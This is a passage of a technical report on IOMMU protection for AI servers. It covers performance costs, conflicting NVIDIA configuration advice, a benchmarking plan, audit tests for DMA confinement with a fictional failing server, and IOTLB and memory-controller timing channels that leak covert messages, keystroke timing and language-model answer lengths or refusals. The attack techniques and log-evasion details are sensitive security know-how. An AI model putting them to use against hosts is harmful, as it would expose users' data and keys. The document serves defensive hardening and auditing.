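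Most published performance losses from the IOMMU were measured on ordinary TCP traffic. Training and inference move most of their data over NVLink and RDMA, which avoid some sources of IOMMU overhead but are subject to others.

### Four separate costs

*Characterizing IOTLB Wall for Multi-100-Gbps Linux-based Networking* divides IOMMU overhead into IOVA allocation, IOTLB purges and IOTLB misses. GPU servers can also lose performance when traffic between devices takes an indirect route.

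| Cost | What takes the time | Traffic that pays it | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and unmapping | The kernel allocates IOVAs and edits page tables | Ordinary networking and storage, especially small transfers | Busy processor cores |
| Invalidation waits | A core waits for the IOMMU to purge a translation | The same traffic, in strict mode | Busy processor cores |
| IOTLB misses | The IOMMU reads the page tables before a transfer can proceed | Any translated traffic that touches many pages, including RDMA | Low throughput with idle cores |
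| Detours | Requests between devices travel up to the root complex and back | GPUDirect, and GPU-to-GPU copies over PCIe | Only these transfers slow down |

Faster processor cores can reduce the first two costs. They don't help with IOTLB misses, because the delay is in the IOMMU.

### Why fast links run into a wall

A device can have only a limited amount of data in transit to memory. Farshin and Rizzo put the buffer for PCIe writes at about 32 KiB. At 200 Gb/s, that buffer fills in

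32,768 bytes × 8 ÷ 200 Gb/s ≈ 1.3 microseconds,

so writes have to finish within 1.3 microseconds on average, or the link slows down. One IOTLB miss takes about a quarter of that time, at the estimated 330 nanoseconds. The limit for reads is about 2.6 microseconds, because their buffer is twice as large.

Farshin and colleagues measured the IOMMU's effect on throughput in *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (2023). Their server had an Intel Xeon Gold 6346 and a 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card, and received TCP data over 384 connections in 1,500-byte packets. With the IOMMU off, it reached about 185 Gb/s, where the processor became the limit. With the IOMMU in lazy mode, it started dropping packets at about 130 Gb/s and never got much above 150 Gb/s, although the processor was at most 60% busy. Across packet sizes, the IOMMU reduced throughput by up to 20%.

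The number of misses explains the limit. One MiB of data fills about 725 packet buffers, and two buffers share a 4 KB page, so the card needs translations for roughly 360 pages. Farshin and colleagues measured about 420 misses per MiB. With larger packets that each filled most of a page, misses fell to about 365 per MiB and the trouble started at about 150 Gb/s instead. Converting both results to misses per second gives

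15,500 MiB/s × 420 ≈ 6.5 million,

17,900 MiB/s × 365 ≈ 6.5 million.

The match suggests that this processor could handle about 6.5 million misses per second, whatever the packet size.

When the server drops packets, the kernel holds some buffers while it waits for the missing data, so it returns buffers to the card out of order. Neighbouring buffers then no longer share a page, which causes more IOTLB misses and, in turn, more drops. When Farshin and colleagues deliberately dropped about 3% of packets, misses per MiB rose by up to 2.5 times.

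The slowdown also depends on the hardware and its settings. At 100 Gb/s, two older Xeons lost throughput but the Xeon Gold 6346 did not. At 200 Gb/s, an AMD EPYC 74F3 lost less than the Intel machine but needed packets larger than 3,000 bytes to reach full speed. Network cards can combine received packets or split large outgoing blocks themselves, and both features reduce misses.

These results differ from the test that found a 29% loss in strict mode, where lazy mode reduced throughput very little. The workloads may explain the difference. That test ran 16 streams instead of 384, and it probably used larger packets, because it reached 197.9 Gb/s and 1,500-byte packets can carry only about 188 Gb/s of data on a 200 Gb/s link. Losses can vary widely between servers with the same link speed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for an operator's own servers.

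### What larger pages change

An IOTLB with 64 entries, the size that earlier experiments suggest for some Intel processors, covers very little memory with 4 KB pages:

64 × 4 KB = 256 KB.

With 2 MB pages it covers

64 × 2 MB = 128 MB.

The test server had 32 receive queues, each with 1,024 buffers of 2 KB, for a total of 64 MB. The cache could cover 0.4% of that with 4 KB pages, while 32 entries could cover all of it with 2 MB pages if the buffers were next to each other in memory.

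Farshin and colleagues changed the kernel's packet allocator to use 2 MB pages. Misses fell by up to a factor of ten, and the throughput loss shrank to 5% for 1,500-byte packets and almost nothing for larger ones. *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) found a similar difference in a program that controlled its network card directly. With small packets, the IOMMU reduced the program's performance by 62% when it used 4 KB pages and not at all when it used 2 MB pages.

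The kernel version is harder to use on a production server. Linux needs 512 adjacent free pages to make one 2 MB page, and these become scarce on a machine that has run for a long time. Reserving a fixed pool at boot avoids having to find them, but in one test of this, the buffers fell out of order and misses began to increase after about two minutes.

Larger mappings also weaken confinement. The prototype keeps each 2 MB page mapped while the card's driver reuses the buffers inside it. Farshin and colleagues argue that this is not a critical concern if the pages hold only I/O data. That understates the risk from a hostile card, which could still change packets after the firewall has checked them, even in strict mode.

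### Making misses cheap

Strict mode removes every translation after use, so the first access to each new mapping has to miss in the IOTLB. In Fast & Safe, Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that the kernel should shorten the time each miss takes instead of trying to avoid misses.

The IOMMU looks up IOVA page 0xffe45, from the first example, by following entries 0, 3, 511 and 69 through four levels of tables. The next page, 0xffe46, uses entries 0, 3, 511 and 70. If the IOMMU already has the first three entries in its page-table caches, a miss on 0xffe46 takes one memory read, for the last entry, instead of four.

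With the kernel changes described earlier, the IOMMU finds the upper-level page-table entries it needs in its caches much more often. Neighbouring IOVAs share these entries, and the entries stay cached longer because the kernel purges the page-table caches less often. Unmapping a transfer's pages together also saves processor time.

The evidence for Fast & Safe's low overhead comes from TCP traffic. xlab-uiuc describes a set-up in which one server sends data to another through the ordinary Linux network stack, and the receiver runs in strict mode.

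Linux doesn't appear to have adopted the design as a whole. Roedel's *Merge tag 'iommu-updates-v7.0'* lists nothing like it among the core, Intel or AMD changes for Linux 7.0. Kernel developers may have made similar improvements separately, so an operator should measure strict mode on the current kernel before adapting the published patch.

### How much of this applies to AI traffic

RDMA programs avoid most mapping work by keeping memory pinned between transfers, which they do for reasons unrelated to the IOMMU. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* warns that pinning GPU memory can take up to milliseconds and recommends keeping it pinned after a transfer. Communication libraries often do the same with host memory. After start-up, RDMA programs therefore spend almost no time mapping memory or waiting for invalidations.

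IOTLB misses don't disappear. A 400 Gb/s card that reads through a large region of host memory covers 50 GB per second. With 4 KB pages, it needs

50,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 12.2 million

new translations per second, almost twice what the Xeon in the TCP tests could handle. With 2 MB pages, it needs about 24,000. Newer processors may handle more misses, so this calculation doesn't predict a loss on a current server, but it is a good reason to allocate RDMA buffers from 2 MB pages. The operator should confirm the benefit with the miss counters, because some drivers create 4 KB mappings even when the program uses larger pages.

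The largest measured loss for AI traffic comes from ACS redirection, which sends traffic between PCIe devices through the root complex instead of directly through the switch. In Yan's tests, it cut GPUDirect throughput by 78% on bare metal. Turning off the IOMMU to recover that speed removes protection from all of host memory, when the problem may be a setting on two switch ports. NVLink traffic between GPUs has none of this overhead.

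The TCP results matter little for answering users' requests. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second and sends 200 bytes for each, including packet headers, would use 16 Mb/s, less than a ten-thousandth of a 200 Gb/s link. Latency deserves more attention than throughput here, since Rubin and colleagues cite production data centres where inefficient memory protection made the slowest requests slower by orders of magnitude.

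Strict mode matters more when a server loads weights over TCP. At the speeds measured in the strict-mode test, a 140 GB model would take about 8.0 seconds to arrive in strict mode and 5.7 seconds in lazy mode. The extra 2.3 seconds is acceptable if the server loads a model once a week, but may not be if it constantly swaps models.

Recent measurements on GPU servers are scarce. The 2025 papers on Alibaba's Stellar and IBM's Vela compare network designs and virtual machines. In *swiotlb Under Pressure*, a conference talk proposal from NVIDIA, Tătulea (2026) says that managing bounce buffers for fast network cards in confidential virtual machines can add substantially more overhead than the copying itself. No published study seems to compare all four IOMMU settings (off, passthrough, lazy and strict) on a current eight-GPU server running training or inference.

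Tătulea also points out that receive buffers normally stay mapped while a driver recycles them. Strict mode should therefore slow packet reception less than a purge for every packet would, but it also protects those buffers less.

### NVIDIA's conflicting advice

NVIDIA's guides give several reasons for turning the IOMMU off, and some concern correctness rather than speed. The most serious warning, in the CUDA document *Programming Systems with Multiple GPUs*, is that operators must disable the IOMMU on bare-metal Linux to prevent "silent device memory corruption", because CUDA doesn't support direct GPU-to-GPU transfers over PCIe with the IOMMU on.

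NVIDIA's *Benchmarking and Configuration Guide* covers GPUDirect Storage, which moves data directly from a drive or network card into GPU memory. NVIDIA's *PCIe Multi-GPU systems* covers Triton, the company's model-serving software. The table lists these guides alongside NVIDIA's advice on NCCL, Grace processors and protection against Rowhammer.

| NVIDIA guidance | Date | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
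| CUDA | Undated | Off on bare-metal Linux, on for virtual machines | Memory corruption in PCIe transfers between GPUs |
| GPUDirect RDMA | 2025 or later (covers CUDA 13.0) | Off or passthrough | All devices must use the same physical addresses |
| GPUDirect Storage | 2025 or later (covers CUDA 12.8) | Off on most systems, but not necessary on Grace Hopper | Failed or slow transfers |
| NCCL | Undated | ACS off on bare metal, on some systems by disabling VT-d | Slow transfers or hangs |
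| Triton | Undated | Passthrough, if the IOMMU is on | Speed |
| Grace platforms | Current guide | Translation | CUDA programs need ATS |
| Rowhammer notice | August 2026 | On and enforcing isolation | Limits a hijacked GPU's access to the host |

On a bare-metal server whose GPUs communicate over PCIe, an operator can't follow both the CUDA guide and the Rowhammer notice. Passthrough doesn't resolve the conflict, because it lets a hijacked GPU reach host memory.

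The corruption warning applies to servers whose GPUs copy data to each other over PCIe, and operators shouldn't ignore it. They can assign the GPUs to a virtual machine, which the CUDA guide supports with the IOMMU on. If the server has to stay on bare metal, they can stop programs from using PCIe peer-to-peer transfers, so that data passes through host memory instead. `NCCL_P2P_DISABLE` does this for NCCL, but other CUDA programs may still use direct transfers, so operators need to check them separately. The warning shouldn't apply to servers whose GPUs exchange data only over NVLink.

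GPUDirect RDMA can work with address translation, although its guide calls the two incompatible. CUDA 8.0 added functions for mapping GPU memory into another device's I/O address space, according to the guide's change log, and Alibaba has run GPUDirect with translation and ATS in production. Operators should check whether their network driver supports translated addresses, then test it.

GPUDirect Storage is easier to give up. Its compatibility mode falls back to ordinary reads through host memory, which slows a serving machine mainly while it loads a model.

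AMD recommends passthrough mode for servers with its Instinct GPUs and advises against turning the IOMMU off. Those GPUs exchange data over AMD's XGMI links, so they don't need direct PCIe transfers between them. Passthrough mode still leaves host memory exposed to DMA attacks.

### A measurement plan

The operator should use a test server of the same model as production, with random numbers in place of the weights, since two of the settings leave memory unprotected. On Intel, the boot parameters are:

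| Setting | Boot parameters | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off | `intel_iommu=off` | Baseline |
| Passthrough | `intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=1` | The cost of having the IOMMU on |
| Lazy | `intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=0 iommu.strict=0` | Mapping work, batched purges and most IOTLB misses |
| Strict | `intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=0 iommu.strict=1` | Waiting for each purge |

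ACS can distort this comparison. Linux turns ACS on with the IOMMU, so a simple on-and-off test combines the slowdown from address translation with the slowdown from redirecting peer-to-peer traffic through the root complex. To separate the two, the operator should first run all four settings with ACS request and completion redirection off, then repeat the lazy and strict runs with both on and, if the server will use it, with ATS. Before each run, the operator can check the `ACSCtl` lines and each group's `type` file to confirm that the settings took effect.

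The workloads should cover each kind of traffic separately:

- **TCP:** iPerf with a few connections and then with several hundred, using both 1,500-byte and 9,000-byte packets.
- **RDMA:** a bandwidth test to host memory with 4 KB and 2 MB pages, then to GPU memory.
- **Model loading:** a cold start from local drives and from networked storage. NVIDIA's `gdsio` can compare the direct path with copying through host memory.
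- **GPU copies:** `nvbandwidth` for speed and the `simpleP2P` sample for correctness. A passed test doesn't rule out rare corruption, so it can't overrule NVIDIA's warning.
- **The real job:** time per training step, or tokens per second and the latency of the slowest 1% of requests.

Farshin and colleagues used the median of five 60-second runs, which is a sensible minimum. At least one run should last much longer, because buffers can take minutes to become disordered. Another should combine network and storage traffic. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025), a study of devices sharing an IOMMU in embedded systems, warns that the central IOTLB in Intel and AMD designs can become a bottleneck under heavy traffic.

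During each run, the operator should record throughput, processor use, packets dropped by the card and IOTLB misses. Intel's `pcm-iio` tool reads the miss counters on Xeon processors, and Linux's `perf` reads them on AMD. Dividing misses by the MiB transferred makes runs at different speeds comparable. If throughput falls while the cores are busy, mapping or purging is the likely cause. If the cores are partly idle and misses per MiB rise sharply, the server has probably reached the IOTLB wall.

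### Turning the result into a decision

A loss in a network benchmark is much larger than the loss to the whole job. Suppose a training job spends 3% of its time waiting for ordinary TCP transfers, and strict mode cuts their throughput by 29%. Those transfers take 1 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.41 times as long, so the job slows down by

3% × 0.41 ≈ 1.2%.

On a fleet of 100 servers, that costs slightly more than one extra server. An operator protecting valuable weights should normally pay it. The cost is easier to judge this way than as a 29% loss, which sounds like a reason to turn the protection off.

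| Result on the test server | Single-tenant server | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mode slows the real job by 2% or less | Use strict mode | Use strict mode |
| Strict mode costs more, but lazy mode is fast | Try lazy mode for drives and GPUs first, and keep network cards and DPUs strict | Keep strict mode for network cards, DPUs and GPUs that run users' programs |
| Lazy mode is slow and misses are high | Use larger packets, the card's packet-combining features and 2 MB pages for RDMA | Do the same |
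| Only GPUDirect is slow | Turn off redirection on the ports that need the direct path | Keep ACS on, and use ATS with verified card firmware |
| GPUs must copy to each other over PCIe | Use a virtual machine, or send the copies through host memory | Assign the GPUs to virtual machines |
| Only passthrough is fast enough | Limit it to one device with verified firmware, and keep weights out of host memory | Don't rent out the server in this state |

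The 2% limit is a starting point, and an operator with less valuable models might set it lower. An exception for passthrough should name the device, the measured gain and a date for repeating the test, since a new kernel or driver may make the exception unnecessary.

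## Testing that the confinement holds

The best way for an auditor to test whether the IOMMU confines a server's devices is to have a device attempt a forbidden request and check that it fails. Finding `iommu.strict=1` on the kernel command line isn't proof, because the option can be present while one network card runs in passthrough mode, or while a PCIe switch delivers a drive's requests straight to a GPU.

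### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | Someone chose the right options | Exceptions for single devices, later changes, and firmware that misreports its own state |
| Read the live state of each device | Linux currently intends to confine the device | A kernel that an attacker already controls |
| Provoke a harmless forbidden access | The IOMMU blocked this request from this device | Other devices and other kinds of request |
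| Attach a test board in a lab | This server model blocks hostile requests from that slot | The firmware of the installed cards, most driver flaws, and differences between the lab and production |

The auditor can read the settings in minutes, and a wrong one can end the audit early. To check the live state, the auditor waits for the start-up services to finish, then reads each IOMMU group's `type` and `reserved_regions` files and the ATS and ACS settings. Almost all of this information comes from the kernel, so a card that altered the kernel during boot could falsify it.

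A forbidden access is harmless if its target is a page of test data. An NVMe drive is convenient for this, because loading a block from the drive makes it write to memory:

1. A small kernel module maps the test page for an idle drive, with permission to read but not to write.
2. The module asks the drive to load a block into the page.
3. The IOMMU should block the write. The page should be unchanged, and the log should name the drive.
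4. The module maps the page again with write permission and repeats the command. This time the block should arrive.

The last step rules out the possibility that the drive wasn't working. In passthrough mode, the drive would overwrite the test page at step 2, which does no damage. To test strict mode, the module can unmap the page and immediately try another transfer to the old address, which should also fail. A blocked transfer can leave the drive needing a reset, so the operator should take the server out of service before testing. The test has to use the host's own mappings because VFIO gives a device a separate domain, and passing the test there wouldn't show which mode the host uses.

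A working drive sends only ordinary requests, but an FPGA board in a lab can also mark an address as already translated or use another device's requester ID. A PCILeech board is enough to show that the IOMMU blocks a device with no mappings. A board that behaves like a real network card is a harder test. Markettos and colleagues used one and found that operating systems' protections fell short. As in the vendor's boot test, the board should first read memory with protection off.

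### Reading IOMMU fault reports

On an Intel server, the test above should produce a line like this:

```
DMAR: [DMA Write NO_PASID] Request device [18:00.0] fault addr 0xbf400000 [fault reason 0x05] PTE Write access is not set
```

The Linux kernel's *drivers/iommu/intel/dmar.c* prints these lines with the type of access, the requester ID, the page address and the reason for the fault, but not the length of the request or the position within the page. The hardware also records whether the device marked the address as translated, according to docs.rs' *ostd 0.8.4*, the documentation of an operating-system framework, but Linux doesn't print that field. AMD's equivalent is an `IO_PAGE_FAULT` event with the device, domain, address and flags.

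An IOMMU fault can occur without an attack. A driver may unmap a buffer too early or give the wrong direction for a transfer. The Linux kernel's *x86 IOMMU Support* describes another cause, in which the firmware keeps using a device, such as a USB controller, after Linux turns translation on. Those accesses fail unless the firmware has listed the memory as reserved. Some older Intel processors can also raise a fault interrupt when there is no new fault, and FreeBSD works around this error on Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge and Haswell.

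An auditor should therefore ask for an explanation of each repeated fault rather than an empty log. Faults that began with a driver update and always involve the same driver are probably caused by a bug. Faults from one card at many unrelated addresses look more like an attempt by the card to search through memory.

A flood of faults can hide the important one. Williamson, in *iommu/vt-d*, limited the rate of messages because they could make a server unresponsive. The limit at first applied to each interrupt, but one interrupt can report many faults. Safonov, in *iommu/vt-d*, measured under a microsecond to read and clear a fault, and about 170 milliseconds to print it. An IOMMU unit can have up to 256 fault registers, so printing them all would take

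256 × 0.17 seconds ≈ 44 seconds.

Linux now applies the rate limit to each fault and clears any faults over the limit without printing them. By default it prints at most ten messages every five seconds, and all the Intel IOMMU units in the server share that limit. A faulty drive under one processor can therefore use up the limit and prevent Linux from printing faults from a hostile network card under the other.

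Linux log messages can show that fault reports were lost. Linux later prints a count of the messages it dropped, in a line containing "callbacks suppressed". It also prints "handling fault status reg" followed by a number. The lowest bit of that number means that the hardware ran out of registers, and the next bit means that faults are waiting. A value of 2 is normal, but 3 means that the hardware may have lost some faults before Linux could read them. In either case, the operator should stop the device producing the most faults and watch for faults from the others.

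Many dangerous accesses never cause a fault at all:

| Access | Why the IOMMU reports nothing |
|---|---|
| Other data on a page mapped for the device | The mapping permits it |
| A buffer the kernel has just unmapped, in lazy mode | The cached translation still permits it |
| A region the firmware reserved for the device | The mapping permits it |
| Any host memory, in passthrough mode | The IOMMU permits everything |
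| A GPU behind the same switch, with redirection off | The request never reaches the IOMMU |
| An address marked as translated, with ATS on | The IOMMU normally doesn't check the page |
| Host memory early in the boot | Translation isn't on yet |

Future Intel servers may narrow the ATS gap. The VT-d specification that Intel (2026) published in April includes an optional Host Permission Table, which records each device's permissions for physical pages. An auditor should ask whether the processor has this table and whether the installed kernel uses it.

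A switch port that blocks a request under its ACS settings reports a PCIe error instead of an IOMMU fault, so the auditor needs both logs.

### Catching changes across a fleet

A server that passes the test can later fail it without anyone deciding to weaken its protection. A firmware update can reset VT-d or pre-boot protection to the factory setting. A new kernel can have a different default, as Ubuntu's did between 22.04 and 24.04. Performance fixes are harder to track, because an engineer may apply one by hand to a single slow machine and never record it.

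Following the kernel's own documentation can accidentally weaken the confinement. *x86 IOMMU Support* suggests `iommu=pt` for problems with AMD integrated graphics. A technician who tries it to fix a display also puts the server's network cards in passthrough mode.

Every server should send the following to a separate machine at each boot, once its start-up services have finished:

| Record | Change it can reveal |
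|---|---|
| Firmware version and exported firmware settings | An update that reset an option |
| Kernel version and command line | A new default or an added parameter |
| IOMMU lines from the boot log, and a hash of the DMAR or IVRS table | A missing interrupt controller or a new reserved region |
| Each device's serial number, firmware version, driver, group and `type` | A replaced card, a kernel quirk or a script that changed the mode |
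| ACS and ATS settings of every port and device | A `setpci` command or a card that newly advertises ATS |
| VFIO's no-IOMMU and unsafe-interrupt options | A workaround left in place |
| IOMMU faults, suppressed messages and PCIe errors | A faulty or hostile device |

The separate machine compares each record with an approved one for the same server model and withholds the key to the weights if they differ. It should match devices by serial number and slot, because adding a card can change the other devices' bus numbers. Servers that rarely restart should also send the record daily.

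A compromised kernel could send a false record. Measured boot can independently confirm which kernel and command line the server loaded, but not settings changed afterwards.

### An audit with one failure

gpu-12 is a fictional bare-metal server with eight GPUs. Each GPU shares a PCIe switch with one network card and one NVMe drive. The operator allows the network cards to reach the GPUs directly but not the drives, and has turned ATS off.

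| Check | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel command line | Translation, strict mode, `pci=noats` | As expected |
| Boot log | "Translated", "strict mode", interrupt remapping enabled | As expected |
| `type` of every group | `DMA` | As expected |
| ACS record from the last boot | `ReqRedir+` above all eight drives | As expected |
| Each drive writes to a read-only test page | Eight faults, pages unchanged | As expected |
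| **Each drive reads a test buffer on the GPU beside it** | **Eight faults, no data** | **Seven faults; drive 5 received the data** |
| Test board in a lab server of the same model | No successful reads | As expected |

For the failing check, the module gave each drive the PCIe address of a test buffer in GPU memory. Any request for that address that reaches the IOMMU must fail, because Linux never uses the address ranges of PCIe devices as IOVAs. Drive 5 received the data and the log showed no fault, so its request had not reached the IOMMU.

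The auditor reads the port above drive 5 and finds `ReqRedir-`. The record from the last boot shows `ReqRedir+`, so someone changed the port while the server was running. According to the maintenance log, an engineer investigating slow GPUDirect transfers had used `setpci` nine days earlier to clear ACS on every port of the fifth switch, although only the ports above the network card and the GPU needed to change. The IOMMU groups stayed the same, as they do after any `setpci` change.

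The operator turns ACS redirection back on at the port above the drive, moves the intended GPUDirect settings into `config_acs`, and repeats the test. Restarting the server before the audit would have restored the port's setting and hidden the problem.

The operator can't tell from the logs whether drive 5 read any weights during those nine days. The operator can compare the drive's firmware with the vendor's release, but the drive itself supplies the version number and perhaps the firmware image. If the weights are valuable, replacing and destroying the drive costs little by comparison.

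### What permission checks cannot show

A server can pass every test in the table and still leak information through timing. The IOMMU stops one customer's device from reading another customer's memory, but the devices may share the IOMMU's cache or the memory behind it. One customer can then measure how much the other's activity slows their own transfers.

*DEVIOUS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on the IOTLB of an Intel Xeon Silver 4316, which has 32 sets of eight translations for 4 KB pages. The attacker's GPU fills one set with its own translations, waits, and uses them again. If another device has used that set during the wait, one of the attacker's translations is gone and the transfer that needs it takes longer.

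Cooperating programs using two GPUs assigned to separate virtual machines sent hidden messages through one set at 2.54 kilobits per second, with a 2.18% error rate. Using 16 sets raised the rate to 40.64 kilobits per second. The attacker's GPU could also detect when packets reached another virtual machine's network card, to within about a millisecond, which reveals the timing of someone's keystrokes over SSH, a remote login protocol. In another test, a remote machine connected by RDMA identified which of 100 websites a victim was viewing with 98.9% accuracy.

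These attacks require devices that share an IOMMU unit. On Linux, the folders under `/sys/class/iommu` list the devices belonging to each unit, so a provider can check whether devices share one before assigning them to different customers. On Xeon processors with IOTLB counters, monitoring those counters can also reveal an attack. Kim and colleagues report an overhead below 5% for their detector.

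Separate IOMMU units don't remove the problem entirely. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a channel between GPUs with separate IOMMU units and no NVLink. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own pinned buffer in host memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, its IOMMU reads more page-table entries from host memory. Those reads appear to compete with the attacker's at the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles memory requests.

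On a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, a victim writing 4 GB/s across many pages slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, but the same traffic confined to a few pages didn't. Turning the IOMMU off removed the delay, and turning it back on restored it. This is good evidence that the IOMMU is involved, but Song and colleagues didn't observe the page-table reads directly or test passthrough mode. They reproduced the timing channel on two servers with Blackwell GPUs, where they couldn't turn the IOMMU off.

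| What the attacker learns | Best result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A message from a cooperating program | 20 bits per second, no errors in 512 bits | About 9% errors at 100 bits per second |
| The length of a language model's answers | Rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths | 0.71 to 0.80 when the model could end its own answers; the attack failed on three of nine new processes |
| Whether the model refused a request | 95.5% balanced accuracy on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | Unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B; no signal on Mistral-7B, which didn't give shorter refusals |

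The victims in the successful language-model attacks kept part of the model in host memory and wrote to that memory steadily. The attack also needed requests to arrive at least a couple of seconds apart. It revealed nothing about a server running vLLM, a common serving program, that offloaded its cache to host memory in short bursts. A busy server that keeps its whole model in GPU memory is probably a poor target for this attack.

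None of these channels reads weights, and like the channels between GPU partitions, they are too slow to send out a large model. Sending 140 GB would take about 319 days even at the highest IOTLB rate. However, a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 13 seconds at 20 bits per second, so the main concern is keys and users' privacy. Turning off the IOMMU to hide the length of a model's answers would create a far worse leak by exposing all of host memory.

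A better defence is to give each customer GPUs and host memory attached to a separate processor. On the two-processor server, a victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when the two shared a memory controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. This arrangement usually separates only two customers per server, so a provider with stricter requirements should rent the whole server to one customer.
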